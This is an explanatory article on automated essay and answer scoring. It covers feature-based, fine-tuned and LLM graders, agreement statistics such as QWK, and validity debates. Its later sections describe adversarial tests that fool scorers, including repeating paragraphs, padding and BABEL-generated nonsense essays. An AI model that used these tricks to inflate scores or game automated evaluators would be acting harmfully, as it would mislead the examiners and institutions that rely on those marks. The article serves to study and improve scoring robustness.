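# Robustness of Automated Essay and Answer Scoring to Unusual Responses and Superficial Features

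## How machines score written answers

In automated scoring, a computer program marks written work. The program gives each answer, whether a single sentence or a full essay, a mark on the scale that human markers use for the same task. The main attraction has always been lower cost, since reading answers is the slow and expensive part of any exam that is not multiple choice.

Automated essay scoring began in December 1964, when Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut. His program measured 30 properties of each of 272 school essays, such as average word length and the number of commas. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) reports that a weighted combination of these properties correlated at 0.71 with teachers' judgements.

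Sixty years later, automated systems are widely used in parts of the testing industry to score essays and other open answers, according to *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026). Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, names two admissions tests where machine scoring of essays is well established, the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Texas uses machine scoring in its state school tests. Ofqual is more cautious. Its rules don't allow AI alone to decide a student's mark, although it supports work on AI as a check on human markers.

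### Essay scoring and content scoring

Essay scoring judges how well something is written. One widely used task comes from ASAP, a collection of school essays released for a public competition in 2012. Students had to write a letter to their local newspaper persuading readers to agree with their opinion on how computers affect people. One student argued, in about 235 words with many misspellings, that computers help with research, provide entertainment and let people talk to others far away. The letter received a 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. According to Li and Ng (2024) in *Automated Essay Scoring*, it received this score because it takes a position and has a recognisable beginning, middle and end, but barely develops its reasons and relies on "so as you can see" as a transition three times.

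Content scoring judges whether the content of an answer is correct. *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring* (2019) gives the example of a science question about voltage. The teacher's reference answer is "Voltage is the difference in electrical states between two terminals". One student wrote nearly the same words but spelled two of them "electrial stat". Another called voltage a "measurement between the electrical states" of a battery's positive and negative terminals. The scorer should decide whether each answer has the same meaning as the reference answer, regardless of spelling.

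Spelling and grammar may count for a large part of the mark in an essay exam. The national school-leaving exam in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) gives 20 of its 60 points for spelling and grammar and 25 for content. So it may be fair on some tests, but not others, to award marks for superficial features, which a program can measure without understanding the text.

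### A feature-based engine

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL, has used the e-rater scoring engine since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version that reduces every essay to ten numbers.

Four of these are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The letter contains 13 plain misspellings. If the engine detected them all and counted them under mechanics, it would add 1, divide the total of 14 by the 235 words to get about 0.06, and take the logarithm. It adds 1 because many essays have no errors of a given type, and so many zeros are awkward for the statistics. Attali and Burstein point out that this makes longer flawless essays look cleaner, since one of 100 words gets a rate of 1/100 and one of 400 words gets 1/400. Length therefore still has a small effect on the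 features, although dividing by it was meant to remove that effect.

The engine also computes two numbers for structure. For the first, it splits the essay into introduction, main points, supporting ideas and conclusion, then measures how far it falls short of a five-paragraph model with three supported main points. A fourth main point gets no extra credit. The letter, with its opening, three numbered reasons and closing sentence, might do rather well on this measure. The second number is the average length of those parts, used as a measure of development. Two more numbers measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the letter's vocabulary with that of essays on the same topic that people have already marked. One is the mark, from 1 to 6, whose essays have the most similar words, and the other is how similar the letter's words are to those of the best essays.

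All ten are proxies, measurable features that correlate with quality in ordinary answers and are used in its place to calculate the score. Page had already distinguished what a human judge cares about, such as "aptness of word choice", from what the computer measures, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

The engine then puts each feature on a common scale, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and combines them:

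mark = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

The z's are the standardised features and the w's are their weights. The constants a and b rescale the result so that the machine's marks have the same average and spread as a human marker's. The training data are human-marked essays, which supply the averages, the comparison vocabularies and usually the weights, though the designers can set weights by hand. Organisation and development had the largest weights in the models that Attali and Burstein fitted. The two features for topic vocabulary, which are the engine's closest measure of what the letter argues, made up 15% of the weight on average.

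An expert can inspect the whole calculation, trace a score of 3 back to the features that produced it, and remove any feature that seems improper. Williamson lists this as the only type of trained system whose marks are fully interpretable. Its design also guarantees that the same text always gets the same mark.

### A fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model has no list of features. Its designers take a neural network that has already learned the patterns of a language from a very large body of text, and train it further on answers that people have marked. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, did this at ETS with DeBERTa, a successor to Google's BERT. (Their title uses "LLM" in a broad sense. DeBERTa does not write text.)

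Such a model would first split the newspaper letter into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "computer" is likely to be one token, while "cwayshion", apparently the student's attempt at "equation", would be split into several. The network converts each token into a list of numbers. Each of its twelve layers then recalculates every list using the others, so that the numbers for a word depend on the words around it. A special marker at the start of the text also gets a list, which by the last layer serves as a summary of the whole letter. A small extra network, the regression head, turns this summary into a single number, say 3.4, which rounds to a mark of 3.

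Training compares the model's scores with human marks. If the markers gave an answer 3 and the model gives it 4.2, the squared error is 1.44, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce it. Ravindran and Choi trained their model on 15,528 essays by students in grades 6 to 12 and tested it on 10,356 others.

The designers can examine the marked essays and every internal weight, but the weights are unlabelled, and none of them stands for organisation or spelling. If long essays tended to earn high marks in the training set, the model may have learned to use length as a proxy for quality, even though nobody chose it. The designers also did not choose the text on which the network first learned the language. In Williamson's view, nobody knows whether the marks rest on relevant features until somebody investigates. The available tools for investigating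 can produce misleading explanations.

### An LLM grader

An LLM grader uses a generative large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In the simplest design, which *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) calls direct holistic scoring, the prompt contains the mark scheme, the student's letter, usually the task, and an instruction to give one overall mark. The model generates the mark as a continuation of that text. Other designs obtain a separate mark for each trait and combine them, or have the model extract the relevant passages before it scores them.

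*Reasoning-Intensive Regression* (2025) includes a full prompt of this sort for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The prompt gives development and support 40% of the mark, organisation 30%, language and style 15%, fulfilment of the task 10% and mechanics 5%. It also tells the model not to use length or sophisticated vocabulary as direct proxies for quality. If the model follows the prompt, the letter's misspellings would matter very little and its thin reasons a great deal, but only tests can show whether it does.

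This design relies on a mark scheme where others rely on marked essays. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations mark answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between the marking models explained 0.2%. When Lin separated the parts of the mark scheme, the official answer accounted for nearly all of its effect. However, models wrote all the answers being marked, and student answers are messier.

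The model's scores depend on both the mark scheme and the enormous body of text the company used to train the model. The designers of a scoring system neither choose nor see that text. They also no longer have a guarantee that scores will be consistent, since the same letter may get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results on a common set of ten short-answer questions and found that the newer GPT-type models agreed with human markers substantially less than BERT-type models did. However, the best results it cites for prompting alone came from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the size of that gap may well be out of date.

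Some systems combine these approaches. Walsh and Ivan built one for a test of personal and professional skills, such as collaboration. GPT-5 series models judge whether an answer shows particular behaviours, and a simple regression converts those judgements into a mark. The regression required human ratings from a set of 26,571 answers, but it lets the designers inspect the final step, as with e-rater.

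### How developers report accuracy

Developers normally report how well a system's marks agree with human marks on answers kept out of training. The usual statistic is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which was the sole measure in the ASAP competition and is still the most widely used in essay scoring, according to *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026). It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

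QWK = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ ] / [ Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ ]

Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers to which the human gave mark i and the machine gave mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of marks were independent. It equals the number of answers the human gave mark i, times the number the machine gave mark j, divided by the total number of answers. Both sums run over every pair of marks. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

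Take 20 invented answers to a question marked 0, 1 or 2.

| | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Human 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Human 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The human and the machine agree on 16 answers and differ by one mark on four, so the upper sum is 4 × 1² = 4. In the lower sum, the four cells where the marks differ by one each have an expected count of 5 × 10 / 20 = 2.5 and a weight of 1² = 1, which gives 10 in all. The two corner cells, where the marks differ by two, each have an expected count of 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 and a weight of 2² = 4, which adds another 10 and brings the lower sum to 20. QWK is therefore 1 − 4/20 = 0.80.

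The four disagreements could instead be as large as possible, with the machine giving 2 to two answers the human scored 0, and 0 to two answers the human scored 2. The machine would still agree with the human on 16 of the 20 answers, and every row and column would keep its total. But the upper sum would rise to 4 × 2² = 16, and QWK would drop to 0.20.

Ravindran and Choi's model reached a QWK of 0.87, compared with an agreement of 0.745 between human markers scoring essays on a 1-to-6 scale in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025). Attali and Burstein warned in 2006 that high agreement does not make a program a valid test of writing, because a program that measures only essay length can agree with human markers almost as well as they agree with one another. Agreement on undergraduate work also depends on the model, the prompt and the institution,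 so a figure from one setting may not apply to another (*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution*, 2026).

QWK also changes little when a few answers are badly misscored. In a set of 1,000 answers with the same proportions as the table, QWK is again 0.80. If five students who deserve 0, and would have got 0, find a trick that earns them full marks, QWK falls to 0.78. If the test set happens to contain no such answers, QWK does not change.

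### What robustness means

A scoring system is robust if its marks change when, and only when, the quality being tested changes. High agreement with human markers on ordinary answers does not establish this, because in those answers quality and the superficial features that serve as proxies for it mostly rise and fall together. Robustness can be tested with answers that are strong on one and weak on the other.

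A machine's score can fail to reflect the quality of an answer in three ways. First, an answer may gain marks without getting any better, for example if the writer raised the newspaper letter's mark by padding it with long words. Second, equally good answers may receive different marks. If a teacher would accept both students' accounts of voltage, a machine is wrong to credit only the one closer to the reference wording, or to reject that one for the misspelling "electrial stat". Third, a system may misjudge an answer, often an honest one, because it is unlike anything in the material used to build or check the system.

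Critics raised this last worry with Page in the 1960s, and he summed up their objection as "What about the fellow who is really different?" Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays for creativity and four other traits. His 30 measurements predicted the creativity ratings about as well as the ratings for quality of ideas, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.72. This was a fair reply to the claim that a computer could not cope with creativity in general. But a correlation over 256 essays mostly reflects the typical ones, and it could have been 0.71 even if a very unusual essay had been scored badly.

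## Superficial features and the qualities a test is meant to measure

The knowledge or skill that a test is meant to measure is called its construct. For the newspaper letter, the construct is persuasive writing, and for the voltage question, it is understanding of a piece of physics. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways a mark can misrepresent the construct. In construct under-representation, the assessment leaves out part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, marks vary with something outside it. Messick thought every assessment has both problems to some degree. A scorer that ignored the letter's reasons and gave credit for long words would have both badly.

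Irrelevant variance can raise or lower marks. A physics exam written in difficult English is too hard for weak readers who know their physics, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. A reading test is too easy for a student who already knows the passage, which is construct-irrelevant easiness. Both effects are systematic, unlike random error. The noise from a marker's bad afternoon tends to cancel out over many scripts, but a marker who always dislikes untidy handwriting takes marks from the same students every time.

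### Four hard cases

It is tempting to treat superficial features as irrelevant by definition, but none of them is irrelevant on every test.

Spelling seems the easiest feature to classify, though some cases are hard. A misspelling is direct evidence about the construct in the school-leaving exam that awards points for spelling and grammar, but not in most science answers. Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*, reproduce a question from a British science test about why some wildflowers have a strong scent and bright petals. The mark scheme wants "To attract insects", and a pupil who writes "to atract insecs" has given that answer. But if the answer is the single word "oxygen", as Williamson points out, someone has to decide which misspellings to accept and whether to allow the chemical symbol. Glycogen is a carbohydrate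 that the body stores, and glucagon is a hormone that makes the liver break it down. A pupil who writes "glycogon" may have misspelled either one, so the misspelling could hide a real gap in knowledge.

Within a single test, length can be a sign of either good or poor writing. One letter to a newspaper may be long because the writer supports each reason with an example, and another because the writer makes the same point three times. The Joint Education Oversight Committee's *Comparative performance of Artificial Intelligence Engines in scoring state assessments* (2018), a review for Ohio's legislature, stresses that length can come from elaboration, which gives the marker more evidence for a high mark.

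The link between length and marks is also much stronger in some tests than in others. Perelman (2012), in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, gathered figures from College Board reports, a separate study and writing assessments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When students had 25 minutes, length accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in marks. With an hour it accounted for about 20%, and with 72 hours for 10% or less. In untimed essays for a psychology course, with a limit of 1,250 words, it accounted for 1.7%.

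Perelman, a persistent critic of machine scoring, attributes the strong link between length and score to the short time limit. The figures don't fully establish this, because the tests also differed in their students and topics. Also, if most essays run close to a word limit, their lengths vary too little to affect scores much. But the figures suggest that a scorer trained to credit length on 25-minute essays would have learned something almost useless for scoring coursework.

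Memorised phrases pose a different problem, because the text doesn't show that the writer memorised them. In Messick's example, a musician who happens to have practised the piece set for a sight-reading exam will do well without being good at sight-reading. Similarly, a student could memorise the teacher's sentence about voltage and write it down word for word. The sentence deserves the mark if the question asks for a definition, but it is much weaker evidence if the examiner wants to know whether the student understands voltage, even though it is still true and relevant. A stock essay opening, such as "There are strong arguments on both sides", may also suit the topic well. No marker can settle such cases from the wording alone. It is probably better to set a question that the memorised sentence doesn't answer than to take marks off for using it.

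The e-rater engine gives credit for long and rare words, which Perelman considers the opposite of good writing advice. He cites Ernest Gowers, George Orwell, and Strunk and White, whose guides to English prose favour brevity and familiar words. On their view, replacing "many" with "plethora" or "bad" with "egregious" does not improve an essay. Perelman allows that technical terms are a useful shorthand for scientists and engineers. An examiner of English as a foreign language may also reasonably want to know how many uncommon words a candidate can use correctly. But if a test is meant to measure argument, a plain essay and an elaborate one that give the same reasons should get the same mark.

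Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the construct, and people disagree about constructs. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" in the standards of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics. He thought the answer depended on how compelling the evidence and arguments were in each case. A developer therefore has to decide which features should count before looking at which ones predict the marks.

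### Why agreement with human marks is not enough

Developers can avoid much of this by training a system on human marks and trusting that the markers weighed everything properly. Higgins and colleagues, most of whom worked at ETS, make a clear case that high agreement with those marks is not enough to show that the system measures the right thing.

In ordinary answers, superficial features and quality go together. Students who write well tend to write more and spell better. Page's early work showed that essay length correlates strongly with human marks, and something similar is true of short answers. In the 2012 ASAP competition for short-answer scoring, students' responses to the ten questions averaged between 23 and 59 words. All five prize-winning systems relied heavily on which words or strings of characters an answer contained. The winner, Luis Tandalla, also put a lot of work into hand-written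 patterns to catch the key ideas in each question. Tandalla's system narrowly beat the runner-up, with a weighted kappa of 0.747 against 0.739.

Training gives weight to whatever predicts the marks. Ravindran and Choi's model learned by reducing its squared error, which is the same whether a good prediction came from the student's reasons or from something that usually accompanies good reasons. Three of the five prize-winning short-answer systems used response length, although the markers were judging content. Williamson notes that designers of feature-based engines have to choose whether to include a construct-irrelevant feature such as length, knowing that it may bring the machine's marks closer to human ones.

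The usual test can't expose the problem, because the test answers come from the same pool as the training answers. In the short-answer competition, the organisers put about 60% of the answers to each question in the training set and divided the rest between a public leaderboard and the final test. If length correlated with quality in the training set, it did in the other two sets as well. The students also presumably wrote for a human reader. Williamson cites a 2012 warning that students are very likely to change how they write once they know a machine will mark their work, and that most research had ignored this.

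A system that measures quality and one that measures only the features that usually accompany it can both agree well with human markers. Their scores differ when an answer's features don't match its quality in the usual way. Higgins and colleagues expected such answers once sophisticated test-takers began to look for simple ways to get good scores.

This argument doesn't show that any particular system relies on proxies. Agreement still matters, because a system that can't match competent markers on ordinary answers has little to recommend it. Agreement is also better evidence when the test set is more varied. For example, a set with many short excellent essays and long poor ones would reveal a scorer that only counted words.

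One step of the argument does not apply to LLM graders, because they do not have to be trained on human marks. But a model could have learned to associate polish with quality from its training text, and its developers may still choose a prompt because the resulting scores agree closely with human marks. The agreement they report would be much the same whether the model was responding to the reasons in an essay or to its polish.

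### A scorer that counts words

An invented example shows how far a single proxy can go. Suppose a scorer marks essays from 1 to 6 by this formula and rounds the result to a whole number:

mark = 1.2 + 0.006 × number of words

Here are its marks for ten ordinary essays, also invented, beside those of a human marker.

| Words | Human mark | Scorer before rounding | Scorer's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
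| 150 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 200 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 250 | 2 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 300 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 350 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 400 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 450 | 4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 500 | 5 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 600 | 5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 650 | 5 | 5.1 | 5 |

The scorer matches the human on seven essays and differs by one mark on the other three. In the QWK formula, the upper sum is 3 and the lower sum is 25, so QWK is 1 − 3/25 = 0.88. A developer would normally consider this a very good score.

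Now take the 300-word essay, which got a 3 from both, and paste the whole text in a second time. The essay is 600 words long, and the scorer adds 0.006 × 300 = 1.8 marks. The result goes from 3.0 to 4.8, which rounds to 5. The second copy contains no new reason or example, so a human marker would presumably give the essay a 3 again, or less. (Researchers have tried the same trick on real systems.)

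The same formula is also unfair to honest students. If a student makes an excellent argument in 250 words that a human marker would give a 5, the scorer gives it 2.7, which rounds to 3.

Real engines have more features than this, but extra features only help if the change to the text affects them. E-rater's error rate for mechanics was about 0.060 for the newspaper letter. If the letter were pasted in twice, it would have 26 misspellings in 470 words. The engine adds 1 to the error count, so the rate would be 27/470, or 0.057, which is slightly better than the original's.

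### The objection that human markers do the same

Human markers also respond to length and style, so it can seem unfair to fault a machine for doing so. Perelman himself has supplied some of the evidence for this objection. Perelman (2016) reported that the testing company Pearson had advertised for people to mark PARCC, a set of American school tests, at $12 an hour and expected them to read 20 to 30 essays an hour, which leaves two or three minutes for each. He concluded that such markers are "trained to grade like machines", and that word count largely determines the marks that both they and machines give.

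The correlation between length and human marks doesn't quite prove that markers respond to length itself, just as agreement with human marks doesn't prove that a machine is measuring quality. A marker who cares only about well-developed reasons will also give longer essays higher marks if those essays contain more such reasons. Testing whether markers respond to length requires changing the length without changing the quality. If an essay is lengthened by repeating its text, even a marker with only two minutes to read it would probably notice.

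The Ohio committee's review reproduces Perelman's later analysis of the essays in the Shermis and Hamner comparison, described below. In one set of essays, length accounted for as much as 80% of the variation in machine marks but just over 60% of the variation in human marks. On the face of it, the machines relied more on length.

Some or all of that gap could come from random error, though. Human marks contain errors that no feature of the essay can predict, and a trained scorer smooths many of them out. Two human markers' scores on this set correlated at 0.75, which implies that about a quarter of the variation in one marker's scores was noise. If length accounts for 60% of the whole, it accounts for 0.60/0.75 = 80% of the part that isn't noise. So a machine that predicted the noise-free human mark perfectly would also show a figure of about 80%. (This assumes that the human figure refers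 to a single marker's scores. If it refers to a combination of two, noise explains less of the gap.)

But if hurried markers do give too much credit for length, the system has learned to reproduce their mistake, and its agreement with them is weaker evidence that it measures the construct. Williamson makes the general point that the case for a machine's marks is often only as strong as the case for the human marks behind them. A machine may also make the mistake more damaging, because quirks that vary between markers become one quirk applied to every script, and a student who discovers it can exploit it every time. The objection is a good reason to pay markers properly and give them more time, but it doesn't show that a machine which agrees with bad markers is measuring the construct.

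### Four relations between machine and human marks

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what the machine's marks are supposed to be. Williamson's paper for Ofqual sets out four possible relations to human marks, taken from a 2013 chapter by a different Williamson:

- Prediction: the machine's mark forecasts the one that a human would have given.
- Complement: the machine represents some aspects of the construct better than human markers do, and others less well.
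- Replication: the machine does exactly what human markers do, including what they do badly.
- Improvement: the machine represents the construct better than human markers do, with their good qualities and without their bad ones.

Prediction and replication are easy to confuse because either should produce high agreement with human marks, but prediction can use any method. The invented word-counter predicts human marks well on ordinary essays, though it does not do what human markers do. If a developer's only evidence is agreement, that evidence can support only prediction, not the other three. Williamson cites a 2024 view from assessment specialists that human and machine marks can correlate highly even when they rest on different features, and that scoring engines typically evaluate only a small fraction of what a definition of writing includes. If so, the engines greatly under-represent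 the construct, and a high QWK could hide this.

Even in principle, agreement with human markers is an awkward measure of whether a machine improves on them. One that corrected their faults would have to disagree with them wherever they were wrong. Its developers would need to compare it with a better standard, such as the judgement of several experts given plenty of time.

The usual justification for combining human and machine marks in high-stakes exams is that they complement each other, because the human marker makes sure that everything the test is meant to measure gets some attention and the machine is more consistent. A human reader would also limit the damage from the doubled essay. Developers seldom say they aim to replicate human marking, since that would mean copying its inconsistency too, and they tend to see improving on it as the ultimate goal.

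Williamson also describes a case where agreement between machine and human marks would be nearly enough. The assessment researchers Bennett and Zhang suggested in 2015 that the marks could be interchangeable if the evidence for the human marking were complete and the two agreed almost perfectly. They thought it very unlikely that any real exam would meet both conditions.

### The Shermis and Hamner dispute

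The best-known argument over what agreement between machine and human scores proves began in April 2012. Mark Shermis, then a dean at the University of Akron, presented a comparison of nine companies' scoring engines, written with the data scientist Ben Hamner. It used 22,029 student responses in eight sets from six American states, including 4,343 in the final test. The paper's main claim was that the engines could produce scores similar to human scores, which is a claim about prediction. The university's press release claimed "virtually identical levels of accuracy", and some newspapers reported that machines could now grade essays as well as people.

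Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024, reprinted from 2013) argues that the data don't support even the narrower claim. He first objects that the study never defined the construct. Markers had scored four of the eight sets of responses only for understanding of a text. One question asked what obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to let airships dock there, and the scoring notes listed eight. Perelman was fairly confident that, even though his only programming course was in 1967, he could write a program to score these answers well by counting key words and phrases. In five sets, the average response was shorter than 175 words. The data also had no paragraph breaks, so no one could judge how well students had used them.

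His second complaint is that the study measured humans and machines differently. It compared the two human markers with each other, but each engine with a final mark based on the human scores. The table gives the results in QWK.

| Essay set | What the markers judged | Final mark | Human with human | Median engine with final mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing | Sum of two scores | 0.73 | 0.78 |
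| 2, first score | Ideas, organisation and style | First marker's score | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, second score | Grammar and spelling | First marker's score | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Understanding of a text | Higher of two scores | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Understanding of a text | Higher of two scores | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Understanding of a text | Higher of two scores | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Understanding of a text | Higher of two scores | 0.74 | 0.76 |
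| 7 | Writing | Sum of two scores | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Writing | Sum of two scores | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Only Set 2 has a like-for-like comparison, because there the second marker and the engines all had to match the first marker. On both scores, the second marker agreed with the first more closely than any engine did.

In sets 3 to 6, the final mark was normally the higher of the two human scores. Perelman compares this to a company that tests two applicants for a marking job. One has to match an existing marker, while the other is told in advance that the target is the higher of two markers' scores, and so rounds up when in doubt. An engine trained on such final marks can learn to do the same, but the human markers did not know they would be judged this way. The final marks in these sets averaged 0.12 to 0.18 above the individual markers' scores, and the engines' averages were mostly close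 to the final marks.

Perelman treats the summed marks in sets 1, 7 and 8 as fair to the human markers, but they favour the engines too. When two scores are added together, some of their random errors cancel out, and the sum is easier to predict than either score alone. Imagine a third human marker who is exactly as good as the first two. If the first two correlate at r, and all three make independent errors, the third will correlate with their sum at

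r / √((1 + r)/2)

On set 1 the two markers correlated at 0.73, so a third marker would reach 0.78 against their sum, while the median engine reached 0.80. The third marker and the median engine would both score 0.78 on set 7, and on set 8 the third marker would get 0.68 and the median engine got 0.70. The engines' lead over human markers almost disappears. The result is still respectable for Shermis and Hamner, since on these three sets of summed marks a typical engine predicted the final mark about as well as another human would have.

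Perelman also objects that the study reported no tests of statistical significance. Nine engines, nine sets of scores and five measures of agreement gave 405 separate results, and a few would look impressive by chance. This is a good reason to distrust the best engine's score on any one set, but it matters less for the medians.

Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in 2013 that the criticisms were mostly unsound and that the critics had done little research of their own. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, but said that agreeing not to was one of the conditions for testing the companies' software. He added that some of the data was already online and that others could extend the analysis. A manager of the project defended the short responses by saying that the states themselves classed them as essays. The team had spent three months asking every state for longer ones.

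Later judgements have mostly gone against the stronger reading of the study. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a paper critical of machine scoring for Australia's national school tests, cites a 2016 analysis by Bennett and Zhang as refuting any claim that the engines matched human reliability. Bennett had no obvious reason to be hostile, since he held a research chair at ETS, which had entered an engine in the comparison. Shermis himself was cautious in a 2015 paper quoted by the Ohio committee. He recommended the best essay engines as a second reader in high-stakes tests, once further validity studies had been done, and possibly as a first reader in lower-stakes tests. He wrote that the technology could not yet determine whether an essay had made a good argument.

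## Answers that gain marks without being better

Over the past 25 years, researchers have tested scoring systems with answers that have outward signs of quality but are not good, and the systems have given many of them good marks. The researchers wrote some of these answers by hand, generated others by the thousand, and made others out of real students' essays.

### Overstability, leniency and random error

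A scorer is overstable if its mark stays the same, or rises, when someone changes an answer in a way that should lower it. Let q be the mark that an answer deserves and m the mark that the machine gives it. If the change turns answer x into answer x′, the scorer is overstable when

q(x′) < q(x) but m(x′) ≥ m(x)

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, use "overstability" more loosely, for large changes to an essay that make little difference to its mark. This includes a mark that falls by a tenth of a point when it should fall by three, which is nearly as bad as a mark that doesn't fall at all.

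Leniency is a different fault from overstability. A lenient scorer might add one mark to everything, so that an essay worth 3 gets a 4 and a scrambled copy worth 1 gets a 2. The two-mark difference is still correct, so a developer can fix the scores by subtracting one from each. Adjusting every score in the same way can't fix an overstable scorer, because the scorer gives the essay and its scrambled copy the same mark.

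Random error can look like overstability in a single case. A noisy scorer might give the scrambled copy a 3 by chance, but over several hundred pairs the noise would mostly cancel out and the average drop would be about right. If the scorer is overstable, the average drop stays too small however many pairs are tested. This is why most of the experiments below use hundreds or thousands of answers.

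It isn't always obvious what mark an altered answer deserves. Scrambling the words clearly makes an essay worse. An essay pasted in twice is no better than the original, but it has the same content, so someone could argue that it deserves the same mark. On that view, a higher mark is a case of oversensitivity, where the mark changes although nothing that matters has. In a writing test, however, organisation counts and repeating the whole essay is surely a fault, so it makes more sense to call the rise overstability.

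### Why a feature-based engine can overrate an essay

A student can raise an essay's values on several of e-rater's features without improving the essay. If an essay makes a single point in one well-supported paragraph, pasting that paragraph in twice more could supply the two main points missing from the engine's five-paragraph model. Padding makes the essay's parts longer, which the engine counts as development. Reordering the sentences doesn't change word length, word rarity or the match with the topic's vocabulary.

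Fluent nonsense can score even higher, because it can have flawless spelling, long words and a "therefore" in every paragraph. None of the ten features in the 2006 version of the engine measures whether one sentence follows from another, so the engine doesn't deduct marks for non sequiturs.

### The "Stumping e-rater" study

ETS investigated these weaknesses seven years before it began using e-rater on the GRE. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited people to try to mislead the system. The 27 who took part included students, linguistics professors and ETS specialists in writing assessment. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. The researchers asked them to write two essays for each of two GRE questions, one that e-rater would mark higher than it deserved and one that it would mark lower, and to explain why.

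The engine and two trained readers then marked the 63 essays from 1 to 6, with 0 for anything off topic. The readers knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer was attempting. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes the results. Of 30 essays meant to get a higher mark from the engine than from the readers, 26 did. The engine overrated 20 of these by at least a point, and three by three points or more. Of 24 essays meant to get a lower mark from the engine, only 10 did.

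The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Repeating one paragraph with a reworded first sentence, a few new key words and the other sentences in a different order also worked well. Some writers also succeeded by rambling or arguing badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

In a companion study in the same volume, e-rater came within a point of a human reader 93% of the time on essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students. On the unusual essays written to mislead it, the figure was 65%. Agreement between the two human readers also fell, but only from 99% to 92%.

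Some of the overrating might have happened without any trickery. The e-rater of the time gave few very high or very low marks, so it would tend to overrate any bad essay, and a writer trying to produce an overrated essay may just have written a bad one. But e-rater should then also have underrated very good essays, and the writers mostly failed when they tried to get essays underrated. The sample was also small, and the writers knew far more about e-rater than an ordinary candidate would. The study is good evidence that the tricks existed, but it doesn't show how often candidates used them.

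Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might give inaccurate marks if it were the only marker in a high-stakes test. ETS later added a check for repetition, which sends repetitive essays straight to human readers, according to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014).

### The BABEL generator

Perelman took the attack much further in 2014 by building the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard. It takes one to three keywords and produces an essay of about 500 words that is mostly grammatical but meaningless. One of its sentences is "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, says that the team built it in four weeks, meeting once a week. They based the design largely on Attali and Burstein's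 published account of e-rater's features, and the essays got high marks from all four scoring engines the team could access.

To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use ETS's practice website for the GRE. The site accepted essays of up to 1,000 words, so he made longer ones by generating two essays from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. *BABEL Generator* reports marks for 38 essays, half on each of the two GRE tasks. All got at least a 4, and 16 got a 6, the highest mark. The paper also records one other essay, which e-rater rejected as off topic with a warning about its length.

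Fourteen of the 16 essays with top marks were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman takes this as a sign that length affects e-rater's marks. It may well do so, but the figure is evidence of this only if the essays with lower marks tended to be shorter.

ETS researchers repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none of them set off a warning. The 2016 version had new features for grammaticality, coherence and the use of source material. It gave many more 3s on three of the tasks, but its marks hardly changed on the fourth and didn't change at all on the fifth, which asked candidates to compare two sources. The researchers concluded that the marks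 were still much higher than the essays deserved.

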